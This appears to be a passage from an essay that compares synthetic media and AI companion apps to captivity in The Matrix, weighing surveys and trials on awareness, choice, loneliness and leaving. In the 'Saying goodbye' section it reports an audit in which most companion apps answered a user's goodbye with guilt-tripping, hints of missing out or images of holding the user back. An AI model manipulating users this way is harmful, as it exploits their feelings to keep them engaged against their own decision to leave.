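Listeners don't always know when their playlists include AI-generated music, though. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57% had at least one such track in their playlists. If these newcomers were typical of the survey respondents, at least 31% of users would have AI-generated music without knowing it.

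They may not be typical, and one track among hundreds is enough to put someone in the 57%. Deezer also licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when people worry about AI-made music. Its best-known figure is that 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and a real one, but if listeners had to get all three right, someone who tossed a coin for each song would fail 87.5% of the time.

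### "Who cares if it's real?"

Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo, tried to explain *The Matrix* to three teenagers who hadn't seen it. He told them it was about a man in a kind of virtual world who finds out there is a real one and badly wants to know which is which. One girl asked why, and then said, "Who cares if it's real?" Reeves told the story to The Verge in December 2021, and Mental Floss retold it in *When Keanu Reeves Described the Plot of The Matrix to Unimpressed Teens*.

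She wasn't deceived about anything. A deceived person has a false belief and usually acts differently once somebody corrects it, whereas a person who doesn't care may have no false belief and won't act differently. One way to distinguish them is to tell them the truth and see what they do. A man who has been playing an AI song all week might shrug when he learns where it came from, or he might feel cheated and delete it.

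Someone who doesn't care whether a drummer is real may care very much whether the voice on the phone is her son's. In Deezer's survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated tracks, which suggests that most people care at least a little whether music is made by AI. People who don't care whether something is real won't bother to check, which makes them easier to fool when it matters.

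Reeves's summary, as he retold it, also left out the machines and the pods. The girl might have been more interested if he had mentioned that the man was lying in a tank with cables in him. Her answer is a fair reply to the film's philosophical question of whether reality matters, but it doesn't address the captivity.

### Choosing a companion

People who use an AI companion, a chatbot that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, are in much the same position as a viewer who knows that what they are watching is synthetic and doesn't mind. The novelist Lauren Oyler describes getting one in *My AI Boyfriend*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. At her editor's request, she answered a questionnaire for the app Replika, paid about $90 for a year and named her companion Matt. When she asked Matt about himself, he said that he had no desires of his own that could conflict with hers and explained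 how his programming determined his tone.

This is closer to Cypher's bargain than to deception about the basic facts, since Cypher knows that his steak is fake and decides to enjoy it. Rabbi Soloveichik had compared Cypher with people who prefer "imaginary realms" to company, and a chatbot partner fits that comparison better than a phone at the dinner table does, because it is meant to take another person's place. Parolari's idea that a comfortable prison needs no bars also fits, as long as the companion is comfortable. Matt mostly wasn't, because he was dull and forgot that he had freckles, and Oyler didn't fall for him.

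She objects to AI companions because they can't be hurt or leave, which has little to do with whether they are real. People in a relationship can affect each other, and either can leave. She thinks this risk is part of what makes love worth having, and that without it there is no other person in the relationship. She sees chatbot relationships as a symptom of loneliness that also makes it worse.

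If she is right, having an AI companion is lonelier than living in the Matrix. The film's captives are wrong about the buildings and the weather, but many of the people they meet are other captives, with minds and troubles of their own. Two people who fall in love inside the simulation really do love each other. Oyler texts her AI boyfriend from a real café, but he has no mind.

The essay is one sceptic's account of an experiment she disliked from the start, so it can't show what most users get out of companions. Surveys at least show how many people use them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of respondents in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person.

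About 33% of the young people had an AI companion and only about 7% had no strong in-person friendship, so at least three-quarters of those with an AI companion also had a strong friendship with a person. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their relationship with the AI a medium rating than a high or a low one. However, nearly half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

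A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share of users. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most of them said it was easier to open up to the software than to certain friends or family members. Plenty of people would also rather confide in a diary than in a relative, so this is less alarming than it sounds.

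Someone who chooses an AI companion because they have nobody else chooses less freely than someone who, like Oyler, tries one for an article. Oyler could see how somebody without "human options" might keep talking to Matt, the companion, out of desperation. Gallup found that young people who lacked any of the kinds of friendship it asked about were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside their family. This suggests that it is useful to ask what alternatives some of them had, though a lack of alternatives doesn't make them captives.

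Users also choose only the companion they start with, and the company can change it overnight without asking them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research on Replika users who felt intense loss when the company changed its policies or software and the relationship altered or ended. The comparison with the film is closer here, because the machines replaced one version of the Matrix with another without asking the people inside.

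### Saying goodbye

Companion apps can make leaving unpleasant, although they can't lock anyone in. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of how six large companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. Five of them used manipulative replies, such as trying to make the user feel guilty, hinting that the user was about to miss something, or describing the companion physically holding the user back. In an experiment with members of the general public, these replies made people stay longer.

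That experiment is good evidence that the replies keep users chatting for a while after they have decided to leave, which is bad in itself, but it isn't evidence that users can't get away. Oyler felt guilty whenever she abandoned a chat without saying goodbye, and her app rewarded her with a hoodie for Matt if she opened it seven days in a row. She then stopped writing to him for about a week, apparently without difficulty.

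Other users do find it hard to leave. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use of their chatbots. Such a person may have a good reason to stay and also have trouble leaving. That is somewhat like Cypher's situation, but unlike that of the people in the film who have never heard of the Matrix.

The best figure on how many people stop using AI companions comes from *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. But 743 people from the first survey never answered the second, and many of them could have lost interest in chatbots or been too absorbed in them to reply.

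A controlled trial also counts against treating companions as unusually addictive. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for three weeks or to play word games. Four weeks afterward, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Loneliness could keep people using chatbots even though they are free to leave. If chatbots make people lonelier, and lonelier people turn to chatbots, a user could end up depending on the thing that caused the loneliness. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether this happens, and they are easy to confuse.

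Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup says it can't tell whether using AI this way makes people lonelier, lonelier people are more likely to use it this way, or something else explains both. The surveys about films have the same limitation.

Studies that follow the same people over time provide slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who kept up AI companionship later had lower wellbeing, and linked this to their spending less time with other people. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted heavier use. Loneliness and chatbot use could be reinforcing each other, or the same ongoing troubles could be increasing both. Moen writes for a company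 that makes an app, though the findings are unfavorable to chatbots.

Randomised trials are better at separating cause from correlation. According to Moen, a single session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. The three-week trial with the word games found no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

Researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a larger trial in 2025, in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned people to a kind of chatbot and a kind of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore only a correlation, though people often cite it as proof of harm.

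The strongest evidence that AI use affects loneliness and social contact comes from an experiment that blocked access to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, met more people face to face, and spent no less time working.

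The effect was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation. If you took one person from each group, and both had started out equally lonely, the one who had given up AI for two weeks would be less lonely only about 53% of the time. Both groups also knew what they were giving up, and people who expect to feel better without their phones or chatbots may report that they do.

The difference was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. But by then about a third of the one-day group and about a quarter of the two-week group had stopped answering, so this comparison is less reliable than the first.

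Roughly four in five of these people had used AI socially at some point, but about 84% used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed. The answers may have been worse than ChatGPT's, but getting them involved talking to other people.

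This result doesn't fit the image of a person trapped in an illusion well. Nobody deceived these users, and most of them mainly wanted help with practical tasks rather than companionship. If AI left them a little more isolated, it was probably largely because it was useful. The experiment also shows that such people can stop using it, since all of them agreed to do so for $40 a week. But it excluded people who refused that offer, and the comparison with captivity is most relevant to them.

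### Where the comparison holds

| | People in the pods | People who come across synthetic media | People who use AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know? | Hardly anyone does | Often not about a particular item, though they know that fakes exist | Yes |
| Did they choose it? | No | Sometimes, but much of it arrives unasked | Yes, though not the company's later changes |
| Can they leave? | Only with help from outside | They can ignore any one item, but avoiding all of it is harder | Yes, though some apps discourage it and some users struggle |

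Synthetic media most resembles the film's captivity when people don't know that what they see or hear is artificial. AI companions resemble it most when they pressure users to stay, but the resemblance is loose because those users can still delete the app. The comparison is weakest for companions on choice, because users choose them. Lack of choice is a stronger parallel for synthetic media, since few people asked for AI songs in their playlists.

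The film's captives stay because they don't know they are captive, so Morpheus can begin to free Neo by telling him the truth. Telling people the truth also helps to some extent with synthetic media. A label identifying a song as AI-made or a warning about cloned voices gives people information they lacked and can act on.

Being told the truth does much less for somebody with an AI companion. Oyler's companion, Matt, repeatedly told her that he was software, and she still felt guilty about hurting him. Rules about how companions behave may be more useful than such reminders. The Yale Review essay mentions that China has banned AI companies from making it a design goal to replace social interaction. A ban on companions guilt-tripping people who say goodbye would be easier to check.
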